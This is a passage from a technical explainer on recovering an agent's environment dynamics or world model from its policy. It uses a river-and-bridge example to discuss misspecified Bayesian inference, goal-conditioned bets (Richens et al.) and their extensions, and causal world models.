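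The variances can help when the means are equal. If $p$ is 0.212, both routes have the same average discounted reward, but only the bridge's reward varies from trip to trip.

### When the true environment is missing

Every policy in these tests came from one of the listed environments, so we can't infer from the accuracies what happens when the true environment is missing from the list. Suppose $p$ is really 0.25, but the investigator's list contains only 0.1 and 0.8. An optimal agent would choose as follows.

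| Steps in the detour | True environment, $p = 0.25$ | Candidate $p = 0.1$ | Candidate $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detour | Detour | Bridge |
| 3 | Detour | Detour | Bridge |
| 4 | Bridge | Detour | Bridge |
| 5 | Bridge | Detour | Bridge |

Each candidate reproduces only two of the four choices, but a procedure that must pick a candidate will still pick one. If she assumes exact optimality, Bayes' rule at least fails visibly, because both likelihoods are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with the same result, in which an agent keeps switching between two listed behaviours and soon contradicts both.

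A noisy behaviour model removes this warning. With $\beta = 10$ and 25 queries at each of the four lengths, the agent takes the bridge about 49 times out of 100 on average. An investigator who starts with equal priors will be over 99% sure that $p = 0.8$ if she counts 48 or more bridge choices, and over 99% sure that $p = 0.1$ if she counts 45 or fewer. One of these happens about 86% of the time, so she will probably be almost certain of a false answer, and a difference of three choices out of 100 can determine which one.

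Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how the posterior behaves as data accumulate when every candidate model is wrong. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the models, the prior and the true distribution of the data. The carrier contains only the true model if that model is among the candidates. Otherwise, it can contain several models, and the posterior may never settle on fixed probabilities for them.

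For a finite list, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, describe Berk's result as convergence to the candidate with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If $\pi^*$ is the agent's actual policy and $w(s)$ is the share of queries made in situation $s$, this divergence is

$$D_i = \sum_s w(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a \mid s)}$$

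It is large if the candidate gives low probability to actions the agent often takes. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

The candidate with the smallest divergence may not have the most similar dynamics. In the example, the divergence per query is 0.46 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.34 for $p = 0.8$. With enough queries, the investigator will therefore become certain of 0.8, even though 0.1 is much closer to the true value of 0.25. The divergence is larger for 0.1 because the agent takes the bridge fairly often, which would be very unlikely if the bridge almost always failed.

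The result also depends on which queries she makes. If she had asked only about the two-step detour, the divergences would have been 0.28 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.38 for $p = 0.8$, and she would have become certain that $p = 0.1$. If one group of queries overwhelmingly favours one candidate and another overwhelmingly favours a different one, she can infer that the true environment is probably not on her list.

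An observer can come to strongly favor one of two candidates even when both are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers the candidates 0.2 and 0.8 for an unknown probability that is equally far from both. At every sample size $n$, the log-likelihood ratio has a more than 32% chance of exceeding $\sqrt{n}/2$ in absolute value, so the observer often becomes convinced of one candidate. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where almost all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

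Bervoets and colleagues show that slower learning can avoid this. Their learner moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer after each observation, and by a smaller fraction as observations accumulate. Its predictions then approach those of the best mixture of the candidates. If the investigator asked only about the four-step detour, such a learner would give 0.8 a weight of about 59%, and the resulting mixture would predict the agent's choices exactly. That mixture is not an environment, though, and 59% is not the probability that $p = 0.8$. A lasting split in her belief would still be useful to see, because slow learning also converges to the truth when the truth is on the list and she can tell the candidates apart.

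### Allowing "none of these"

Posterior probabilities compare candidates with each other. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that they can't establish whether any candidate is correct. We can adapt an example from *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* to the bridge. Suppose the only hypotheses are that the bridge holds exactly half the time and that it holds less than half the time, with every lower value equally likely. After 99 successful crossings in a row, the evidence favours "exactly half" by 100 to 1, even though that hypothesis is absurd.

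An investigator can check whether every candidate is wrong by comparing the observations with each candidate's prediction separately. For the 100 noisy choices at the river, $p = 0.1$ predicts about 12 bridge choices, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and $p = 0.8$ predicts about 83, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If she observes 49, Bayes' rule favours $p = 0.8$ by more than 30,000 to 1. But 49 is more than nine standard deviations from both predictions, so she should reject the whole list.

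Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a general test of this kind that doesn't need an alternative hypothesis. The test simulates actions from the hypothesised policy in the situations the agent faced, and scores how well they fit the policy's predicted probabilities. It then scores the agent's real actions the same way, and rejects the hypothesis if the real score is very unusual among the simulated ones. Fifty simulated sequences were enough in their experiments, even with 20 possible actions.

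One of their scores compared only the overall frequency of each action with the average predicted frequency. It performed very poorly on agents whose action probabilities changed at random, because the averages for different agents became indistinguishable over time. Combining it with other scores solved the problem, though sometimes slowly. The count of 49 bridges has the same weakness, because an agent that ignored the detour's length and took the bridge 49% of the time would produce the same total as one with $p = 0.25$. The investigator should therefore also compare the counts at each length.

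The test was less reliable at rejecting false hypotheses about agents that reacted to a partner's behaviour. It could use only the situations that happened to arise, and a false hypothesis might be wrong only about situations that didn't. When the partner acted at random, which produced more varied situations, accuracy improved considerably for agents based on decision trees but stayed fairly low for those based on neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities. An investigator with black-box access can choose the situations herself, and should include some in which her leading candidate makes an unusual prediction.

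She could measure how far the target's rewards lie from those of the chosen candidate's shadow policies. But eight shadow policies per candidate are too few for a strict test, because a policy that belongs with them would still be the most extreme of the nine about 11% of the time. She would need 99 to reduce this to 1%.

She can also test how her method handles an unlisted environment by removing each candidate from the list in turn and applying the method to policies from it. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, a neuroscience paper, reports this kind of experiment with models of how brain cells connect. When the researchers removed the true model, the probability concentrated on one or two of the others, generally ones similar to it. Almost all the models that received zero probability were among those furthest from the true one. A forced choice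 may therefore help to exclude very different environments, although the bridge example shows that similarity has to be judged by the observed data, not the underlying dynamics.

### An unknown training method

Pan and colleagues trained the target and shadow policies for each task with the same algorithm. In practice, an investigator may not know which algorithm, network or length of training the target's developer used, so she could mistake the effect of a training choice for the effect of an environment. For example, a target that trained for half as long as the shadow policies might earn less reward in every candidate environment and so resemble a policy trained on a robot with weak motors.

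A mismatch in a single training setting can mislead her. Suppose that $p = 0.23$ and the list is {0.19, 0.23}. She trains her shadow policies with a discount factor of 0.9, which puts the threshold for a four-step detour at 0.212, so they take the detour only if $p = 0.19$. But if the developer used 0.99, the threshold is 0.246, and the agent takes the detour. She then wrongly picks 0.19.

Pan and colleagues cite earlier findings that small changes in training settings can lead to very different results. They see this sensitivity as a sign of memorisation. It could also make the attack harder, because an investigator who doesn't know the settings can't produce the right shadow policies. Later training outside the policy's original environment causes a similar difficulty, as in the forgetting experiment by Ye and colleagues.

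One remedy is to train shadow policies with several plausible algorithms and average the likelihood over them. With six environments, three algorithms and eight seeds, this takes 144 shadow policies, compared with 48 for a single algorithm. The investigator can then fit the classifier to policies from two algorithms and test it on policies from the third. If accuracy falls close to chance, she shouldn't trust the classifier's output for a target whose algorithm she doesn't know.

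Even with the right method, an investigator may find nothing that distinguishes the candidates if the policy works well in all of them. There may also be no single correct friction level to identify if the developer deliberately varied friction during training.

### Choosing the candidates

Albrecht and colleagues mention that a list of behaviours can come from experts, automatic generation from a description of the problem, or learning from past data. A list of candidate environments can come from the same sources. A list of robot versions on the market is fairly safe because the manufacturer has made only finitely many. When a quantity such as friction or $p$ can take any value, the investigator has to decide how closely to space the candidates.

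The candidates should be spaced so that each predicts different behaviour. An optimal agent's choices at detour lengths from two to five divide the possible values of $p$ into five intervals. The list {0.08, 0.19, 0.26, 0.39, 0.74} has one candidate in each interval, so exactly one candidate reproduces all four choices, whatever the true $p$ is. If $p$ is 0.25, the matching candidate is 0.26, which the investigator should report as "between 0.212 and 0.299". Any additional candidate would predict the same four choices as one already on the list, and removing a candidate would leave some values of $p$ without a match.

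With a noisy agent, she can space the candidates more closely if she makes more queries. Near $p = 0.5$, 100 choices against a four-step detour give a standard error of about 0.09, so candidates 0.05 apart are too close to distinguish reliably. She would need about 1,300 choices to make that gap two standard errors wide. Equal spacing is also inefficient, because raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the bridge's value by 0.17, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 0.012. The list should have more candidates at low $p$, where the bridge is unreliable.

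Testing a list of candidates takes much more computation when several quantities are unknown. Pan and colleagues' six Hoppers are a light, a heavy, a slippery-jointed, a rough-jointed, a weak and a strong one. The list doesn't include an unmodified robot, or one that is both heavy and weak. Five values each for mass, joint friction and strength would give 125 combinations. With eight seeds per combination, the investigator would have to train 1,000 shadow policies and run each in all 125 environments, compared with 48 policies in six environments for the original list. She could reduce the computation by starting with a coarse list, rejecting candidates that clearly don't fit, and adding new ones around the closest matches. She should also keep a few distant candidates, since the best match on a coarse list can be far from the truth, as when 0.8 was the best match for a bridge that holds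 a quarter of the time.

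## Querying the agent under many goals

Suppose three detours, of two, three and four steps, leave the fork at the river. The investigator can tell the agent which of them it may use instead of the bridge, so each instruction sets a different goal in the same environment. The agent takes the bridge when the alternative has three or four steps, but not when it has two. If it acts optimally, $p$ lies between 0.299 and 0.474. If the investigator had tested only the four-step detour, the range would have been 0.212 to 1.

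She can't get much further this way, because even the two-step detour gives a threshold of only 0.474. She also has to know the agent's discount factor. Richens and colleagues avoid both problems with goals that make the agent bet on how often a transition will happen. They prove that a competent agent's bets determine every transition probability in its environment to within a known error.

### What the theorem assumes

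The environment must be finite, with at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. It must also be *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to see its current state. The river meets these conditions if a failed crossing returns the agent to the fork and a path leads from the far bank back to the fork.

There is no reward or discount factor. The agent either achieves a goal or doesn't, and how long it takes doesn't matter. The simplest goals require it to take some action now, to be in some state at the next step, or to reach some state eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal joins sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report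 the fault.

The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, which may use the whole history as well as the current state. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy on any goal of depth up to $n$:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 48% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent, including how it was trained or whether its preferences are rational.

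### A bet on the number of crossings

To estimate $p$, the investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left and then cross the bridge successfully *at most* $k$ times in $N$ attempts, or turn right and then cross successfully *more than* $k$ times in $N$ attempts. The turn doesn't affect the crossings, but it shows which outcome the agent is betting on. (In the theorem, the action under study and any other action take the place of the two turns.) Because the turn is the agent's first action, the investigator doesn't have to watch any crossings.

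The agent can always get back to the fork and has no deadline, so once it has turned, its success depends only on the bridge. The number of successful crossings, $X$, follows a binomial distribution. For $p = 0.3$ and ten attempts, the chances are:

| $k$ | Left: at most $k$ successes | Right: more than $k$ successes | Optimal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
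| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at $k = 3$, the median of the distribution. A switch at 3 is optimal only if $p$ is between 0.259 and 0.355, so an investigator who doesn't know $p$ can infer that it lies in this range, which is narrower than the one the three detours gave. The method also works for reliable bridges. An optimal agent switches at 5 if $p = 0.5$ and at 9 if $p = 0.9$, whereas no detour could distinguish those two values.

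She doesn't have to try every $k$. If she halves the remaining range with each query, as with the detour lengths, she needs at most four queries for ten attempts and seven for a hundred.

If the agent switches at $k^*$, the natural estimate is $k^*/N$, or 0.3 in this example. The published algorithm subtracts a half from $k^*$ before dividing, which gives 0.25. This is just outside the range consistent with an optimal agent switching at $k^*$, but with 100 attempts the two estimates differ by only 0.005.

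### The error bound

An imperfect agent may make the worse bet if the two chances are close. When it turns left, the investigator can conclude only that $P(X \leq k) \geq (1-\delta)\,P(X > k)$, and a right turn gives the reverse. A switch at $k^*$ therefore implies

$$P(X \leq k^*) \geq \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \geq k^*) \geq \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0$ the right-hand sides are 1/2, as in the definition of the median. With $\delta = 0.2$ they are 0.444, and a switch at 3 in ten attempts implies that $p$ is between 0.240 and 0.376.

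To get a bound for all cases, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality. If $k^*$ is $t$ standard deviations above the mean, $P(X \geq k^*)$ is at most $1/(1+t^2)$. Since it must also be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, $t^2$ can't exceed $1/(1-\delta)$. The same argument applies below the mean. The mean is $Np$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, so dividing by $N$ gives

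$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N} - p\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The two forms are equal because a goal with $N$ attempts has depth $n = 2N+1$. Each attempt has two sub-goals (take the bridge, then reach or miss the far bank), and the turn adds one more. For $p = 0.3$, the bound is 0.145 with ten attempts (depth 21) and an optimal agent. With 100 attempts (depth 201), it is 0.051 even if $\delta = 0.2$.

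These bounds are conservative. With 100 attempts, $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the agent has to switch at 29, 30 or 31, so the estimate is off by at most 0.01. Richens and colleagues show that for small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

An investigator can learn as much from a poor agent as from a good one if the poor agent does no worse on much longer goals. The investigator needs 84 attempts from an optimal agent to bring the bound down to 0.05 at $p = 0.3$, and 840 from an agent with $\delta = 0.9$.

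Rare events are harder to recover. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the event's probability, so the agent could be competent without having learned that the event can happen. The bound is zero for outcomes that are impossible or certain, because an agent with $\delta < 1$ never chooses an impossible outcome over a possible one.

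Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a full table of estimates, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that this term is still ambiguous and also covers video generators and learned simulators. The theorem concerns only estimates of transition probabilities with a bounded error.

### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

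Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve right after their first action, such as "be on the far bank at the next step". They prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy doesn't rule out any value of any transition probability.

The proof uses the trivial dynamics described earlier, in which all actions have the same effect, so every policy is optimal. The shared probability $p$ of reaching the far bank could be anything from 0 to 1. Any behavior by the agent is consistent with both $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$.

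The bets on ten crossings avoid this problem because they compare the bridge's successes with $k$, which the investigator knows, rather than with the results of another action whose effects she doesn't know. Even if all actions had the same effects, an optimal agent would still switch at the median.

The proof also relies on goals being all or nothing. Suppose an agent that maximises only its next reward can either stay put for a sure reward of 0.25 or try the bridge and receive 1 if it holds. Its choice shows whether $p$ exceeds 0.25, and the investigator could find $p$ as precisely as she liked by varying the sure reward. She can therefore sometimes learn the dynamics from an agent with a short horizon, if she has a known quantity to compare them with.

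### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes per action. They used simpler bets, on streaks of successes or failures. The investigator first asks the agent to bet on one success or one failure, to learn which is more likely. If the agent bets on failure, she offers it a choice between $N$ failures in a row and $k$ successes in a row, and raises $k$ until the agent switches to the failures.

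At the river, with $p = 0.3$ and $N = 10$, the probability of ten failures in a row is $0.7^{10} = 0.028$. The probability of two successes in a row is 0.09 and of three is 0.027, so an optimal agent switches at $k = 3$. The investigator can then conclude that $p$ is between 0.245 and 0.302.

Richens and colleagues trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Each agent learned a model of the environment from those steps and then planned optimally with that model. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

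| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

For a given agent, longer goals reduce the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 100 they make almost no difference. The remaining error is probably in the agent's own model, which longer goals can reveal more precisely but can't correct. Over 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If each combination had five equally likely outcomes, the observed frequencies would be wrong by an average of 0.032, close to the 0.031 in the table.

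(These averages seem to cover only outcomes that can happen, although the paper describes them as averages over all transitions. With 20 possible next states, the average probability is 0.05, so estimating every probability as zero would give an average error of 0.05. An agent's model couldn't be wrong by 0.155 on average over all 20.)

To compare agents, Richens and colleagues found the greatest goal depth $n$ at which each agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. The recovered model's average error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so an agent competent at goals four times as deep yielded a model with about half the error.

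The theorem doesn't explain this success, because every agent failed some goals completely, which makes $\delta = 1$ and the error bound infinite. Long streaks help to explain how an agent with an accurate model can fail so badly. Suppose $p$ is 0.30 but the agent's model puts it at 0.32. If the agent has to bet on either 100 failures in a row or 33 successes in a row, it picks the successes. The failures are almost 60 times as likely, so its failure rate on this goal is 98%. An agent's average competence therefore seems to be a better guide than its worst case to how much one can learn from it, at least in this environment and with agents that plan perfectly.

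### Agents that act at random or can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to stochastic policies and to agents that see only part of their environment, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2.

With a stochastic agent, the investigator compares the probabilities of turning left and right, and looks for the $k$ at which left becomes more likely. For $N$ attempts, the error is at most

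$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.2$ and 100 attempts, this is 0.081, compared with 0.051 for a deterministic agent. If $\delta = 0.45$, it is 0.126.

The bound is larger because a stochastic agent can divide its choices between left and right. With ten attempts and $\delta = 0.2$, a deterministic agent has to switch to left at $k = 3$. A stochastic agent can favour left at $k = 2$, where left has a 0.383 chance of success and right has 0.617, as long as it turns right often enough.

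At $\delta = 1/2$, the agent's choices may reveal nothing about the bridge. An agent that chooses its turn by tossing a coin achieves the goal half of the time, whatever the bridge is like. No policy can succeed with probability above 1, so this agent's failure rate relative to the best policy is at most 1/2.

The extension to partly hidden environments is more surprising, because it covers an agent that can't see anything. Suppose the agent at the river is blindfolded. After its first turn, it can move at random and will eventually try the bridge ten times. Without a deadline, this is as good as any other strategy. Only the first turn requires knowledge, because to get it right the agent has to know whether more than $k$ crossings are likely to succeed.

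Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, since the agent could achieve its goal without ever noticing that it had. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, a blindfolded agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the bridge, and its choices would reveal nothing about it. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to finish quickly, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

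### Goals with only two options

In the formal language, a goal such as "at most 30 successes in 100 attempts" is a list of every sequence of successes and failures that satisfies it. The two bets on 100 crossings together cover $2^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{30}$. Cifuentes therefore studied goals with only two sequences, one of successes and one of failures, like the streaks in the experiment.

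To see what streaks reveal, compare $r$ successes in a row with $N$ failures in a row. The successes are more likely if

$$p^r > (1-p)^N, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{r}{N} < \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log p}$$

By varying $r$, the investigator finds the ratio of logarithms to within $1/N$, and the ratio determines $p$. If $p = 0.3$, the ratio is 0.296. With $N = 100$, the investigator can infer from an optimal agent's choices that the ratio is between 0.29 and 0.30, so $p$ is between 0.297 and 0.302.

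Cifuentes proves that the error for deterministic agents with $\delta < 1/2$ falls in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. The proof doesn't cover stochastic agents, for which the best rate Cifuentes shows is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Richens and colleagues had introduced streaks as easier to implement but with weaker guarantees, so this result gives their experiment stronger theoretical support.

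Lu and colleagues use a third kind of bet, between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. An optimal agent switches at the most likely number of successes instead of the median. The table compares the three kinds for $p = 0.3$ and $N = 100$.

| The agent chooses between | An optimal agent's switch places $p$ between | Chance of the better option at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| At most $k$ successes, or more than $k$ | 0.296 and 0.306 | 0.55 |
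| Exactly $r$ successes, or exactly $r+1$ | 0.297 and 0.307 | 0.09 |
| $r$ successes in a row, or 100 failures in a row | 0.297 and 0.302 | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Streaks give the narrowest range, but the agent has essentially no chance of achieving either option, so no training process would reward it for a success and no test could measure its failure rate by counting successes. It could choose well only by reasoning from a model or by generalising from shorter streaks. Bets on at most $k$ successes take longer to write down, but the better option always succeeds with probability at least 1/2, so an investigator with access to the environment can test whether the agent is competent at them.

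### How much competence is realistic

The theorem requires an agent to be competent at goals that few people would train it for, such as crossing a bridge exactly as often as a list of sequences allows. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only about $N$ goals for each transition, not every goal of depth up to $n$. But these goals still concern counts of repeated attempts, and an agent trained to deliver parcels may respond to them arbitrarily.

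The agent also needs a more accurate model to achieve longer goals. Suppose again that the agent plans perfectly but estimates $p$ as 0.32 when it is 0.30. The table gives its worst failure rate on bets about "at most $k$" successes.

| Attempts | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |

With ten attempts, an optimal agent would make the same bets at 0.30 and 0.32, so the error does no harm. But with 1,000 attempts, the agent bets on more than 319 successes when about 300 are likely. Lu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that considers only its current state and goal will exceed that rate on some goal.

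This limits what one can conclude from the statement that even a poor agent reveals the dynamics to any precision if $n$ is large enough. The statement is correct, but no single imperfect agent of this type can meet its condition at every depth. If the investigator keeps lengthening the bets, her estimate will settle at 0.32, and the error bound will stop applying.

She also can't tell from the policy alone when this happens. An agent whose model has $p$ at 0.32 behaves exactly like an optimal agent in a world where $p$ is 0.32, so its answers are consistent with each other. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever an agent fails a set of goals by more than some margin, there is a false environment in which it would pass them. She can therefore claim to have recovered only the agent's subjective dynamics, unless she has outside evidence that the agent is competent.

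The investigator can detect some kinds of incompetence from the agent's bets. If the agent bets on at most two successes in ten but also on more than six in ten, its failure rate must be at least 0.88, whatever $p$ is. The investigator can also estimate the probability of each next state separately and check that the estimates sum to 1. If the estimates for a crossing are 0.3 for reaching the far bank and 0.9 for returning to the fork, at least one set of bets was bad.

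An agent may also know more than its bets reveal. It could model the bridge accurately but miscalculate the chance of at most three successes. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure isn't guaranteed to recover what such an agent knows, whereas methods that use a network's internals might recover it.

To deal with uneven competence, Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time. Their algorithm derives a range for $p$ from the agent's bets, and certifies the transition if the true $p$ lies in that range. For certified transitions they prove an error bound of

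$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.3$ and 100 attempts, this is 0.007 if $\delta = 0.01$, much better than the 0.046 from the formula of Richens and colleagues. But if $\delta = 0.2$, it is 0.078, worse than the 0.051 from their formula, and more attempts can't bring it below 0.07.

The algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can't be used to discover that probability. It is better suited to checking which parts of a known environment an agent understands. In the experiments, errors were much smaller for certified transitions than for uncertified ones. This is nearly inevitable, because the algorithm certifies only transitions where the agent's bets agree with the true probability.

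Lu and colleagues ran a more informative test in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

### Why one goal still isn't enough

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that many environments fit a policy for a single goal, because a goal-conditioned policy contains a separate policy for every goal and the investigator has to query it under many of them. The experimental environment has $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 attempts per bet, she needs about 14,000 queries to estimate all the transition probabilities at seven bets per combination, or up to 200,000 if she tries every $k$ in turn.

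An agent trained only to reach the far bank can't answer these queries, so its policy remains as ambiguous as before. Richens and colleagues compare the need for several goals to the need for several environments in inverse reinforcement learning.

If she wants to know only about one bridge, however, seven bets are enough to place $p$ within a range of about 0.01, provided the agent is optimal at all seven. She could also combine the bets with structural rules to reduce the number of estimates. If she knows that each action either succeeds or leaves the agent where it is, she needs one estimate for each state and action, or 100 instead of 2,000.

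### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model suits this approach because it can accept goals in ordinary language. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, extend the argument to agents that follow instructions. They argue that an agent which achieves a set of intended results, described in language, must have a *partial* world model. This model covers only *affordances*, the combinations of state and action in which the action is likely to have the intended result. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room, so the agent doesn't need to predict in detail what would happen if it reached for the distant block.

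This claim is more modest than the original theorem, and it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that an agent's knowledge is uneven. In their experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues use a language model to propose which actions are possible in tabletop robotics tasks and to predict their results, and a search procedure then chooses among the actions. Restricting the search to affordances left fewer options to consider and earned higher rewards than using a full world model. This supports using language models as predictors, but it doesn't show that anyone can recover an environment's dynamics from a language model's choices.

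The investigator could present the bridge bets to a language-model agent in a sentence or two, without listing $10^{30}$ sequences. These agents usually sample their outputs, so she would probably need the stochastic version of the theorem and would have to repeat each query. She could also ask the agent directly how often the bridge holds. That takes one query instead of seven, but the theorem doesn't cover the answer, because an agent can be competent at crossing rivers and still give a wrong figure.

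## Watching the agent in altered environments

An investigator can also keep the goal the same and change the environment. When Pan and colleagues removed the obstacles from a grid, their agent kept to its old route, even though it received a picture of the whole grid from above that showed the way was clear.

This kind of memorisation reveals the training map because the agent repeats its old route instead of responding to the current map. Suppose the start and the goal are at opposite ends of a row of seven cells, and all walls have been removed from the grid. The agent walks to the third cell, steps up, passes the fourth cell, steps down to the fifth and continues to the goal, taking eight steps instead of six. If this route was optimal in training, the fourth cell must have been a wall, because the agent uses every other cell in the row. An agent that planned a new route would walk straight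 along the row, and the investigator would learn nothing about the old map.

A memorised route is less informative if it is also a shortest route across the empty grid, because no obstacle is needed to explain it. Pan and colleagues show only one agent on one map, so we can't tell from their example how common such memorisation is.

Altering the environment can also show whether a policy reflects its training environment or the current one. If the investigator closes the bridge in plain sight and the agent still walks onto it, its choice probably comes from training and is weak evidence about the river today. If the agent adapts, its choice may reflect current conditions.

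### Finding the switching point

Suppose the investigator tells the agent how she has altered the environment, and the agent then acts well without retraining. Suppose also that the agent makes a single trip, which ends if it falls, and that the detour is worth 0.81. If the agent takes the unaltered bridge, the investigator learns only that $p \geq 0.81$.

She now announces that she will leave the bridge alone with probability $q$ and otherwise remove it. The agent must choose a route before learning which she did. The bridge is worth $qp$, so an optimal agent takes it only if $qp$ exceeds 0.81. If the agent switches at $q = 0.9$, then $p = 0.81/0.9 = 0.9$. If $p$ is below 0.81, the agent takes the detour even when $q = 1$, so she announces that she will reinforce the bridge instead of removing it. For $p = 0.3$, the agent then switches when $0.3q + (1-q) = 0.81$, which gives $q = 0.271$.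 In either case, she can find the switching value of $q$ to within 0.01 in seven queries by halving the range each time.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this idea into a general theorem. Let $\sigma$ be the alteration of interest and $\sigma'$ a comparison under which a different decision is best. The investigator mixes them, using $\sigma$ with probability $q$. If $\Delta_\sigma$ and $\Delta_{\sigma'}$ are the advantages of the first decision over the second in the two cases, the agent is indifferent when $q\Delta_\sigma + (1-q)\Delta_{\sigma'} = 0$, or

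$$q_{\text{crit}} = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta_\sigma}{\Delta_{\sigma'}}\right)^{-1}$$

She can choose a $\sigma'$ that fixes every variable, so she can calculate $\Delta_{\sigma'}$ from the utility function alone. The switching point then gives her $\Delta_\sigma$. At the river, $\Delta_{\sigma'}$ is $-0.81$ when the bridge is gone, and a switch at 0.9 implies that $\Delta_\sigma = 0.09$. (The decision that is best under $\sigma$ is the better one for $q$ above the switching point. The paper's worked example has the two sides the wrong way round.)

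### What the theorem covers

Richens and Everitt represent an environment as a *causal model*, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision to maximise a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

The alterations are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing a value, moving an object by a set distance, and turning every "yes" into "no". The class also includes random mixtures, like the coin toss that decides whether to remove the bridge. An investigator can define all of these without knowing the graph. She couldn't safely make the water level depend on the bridge, because if the bridge already depended on the water level, the change would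 create a loop.

The agent must satisfy a *regret bound*. Under every alteration $\sigma$ in the class, its policy $\pi_\sigma$ may fall short of the best achievable expected utility by at most $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[U \mid \pi_\sigma] \;\geq\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U \mid \pi] - \rho$$

Unlike the failure rate $\delta$, $\rho$ is an amount of utility, not a fraction.

If $\rho = 0$, then in almost all environments the agent's policies determine the causal model of everything that influences its utility. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never its average. The result also requires that the investigator know the utility function and the list of variables, that the best decision depend on the environment, and that the decision not influence any variable that affects the utility.

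The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can keep its utility high whatever changes only if it accounts for the variables that directly influence utility, the variables that influence those, and so on upstream.

### From switching points to causes

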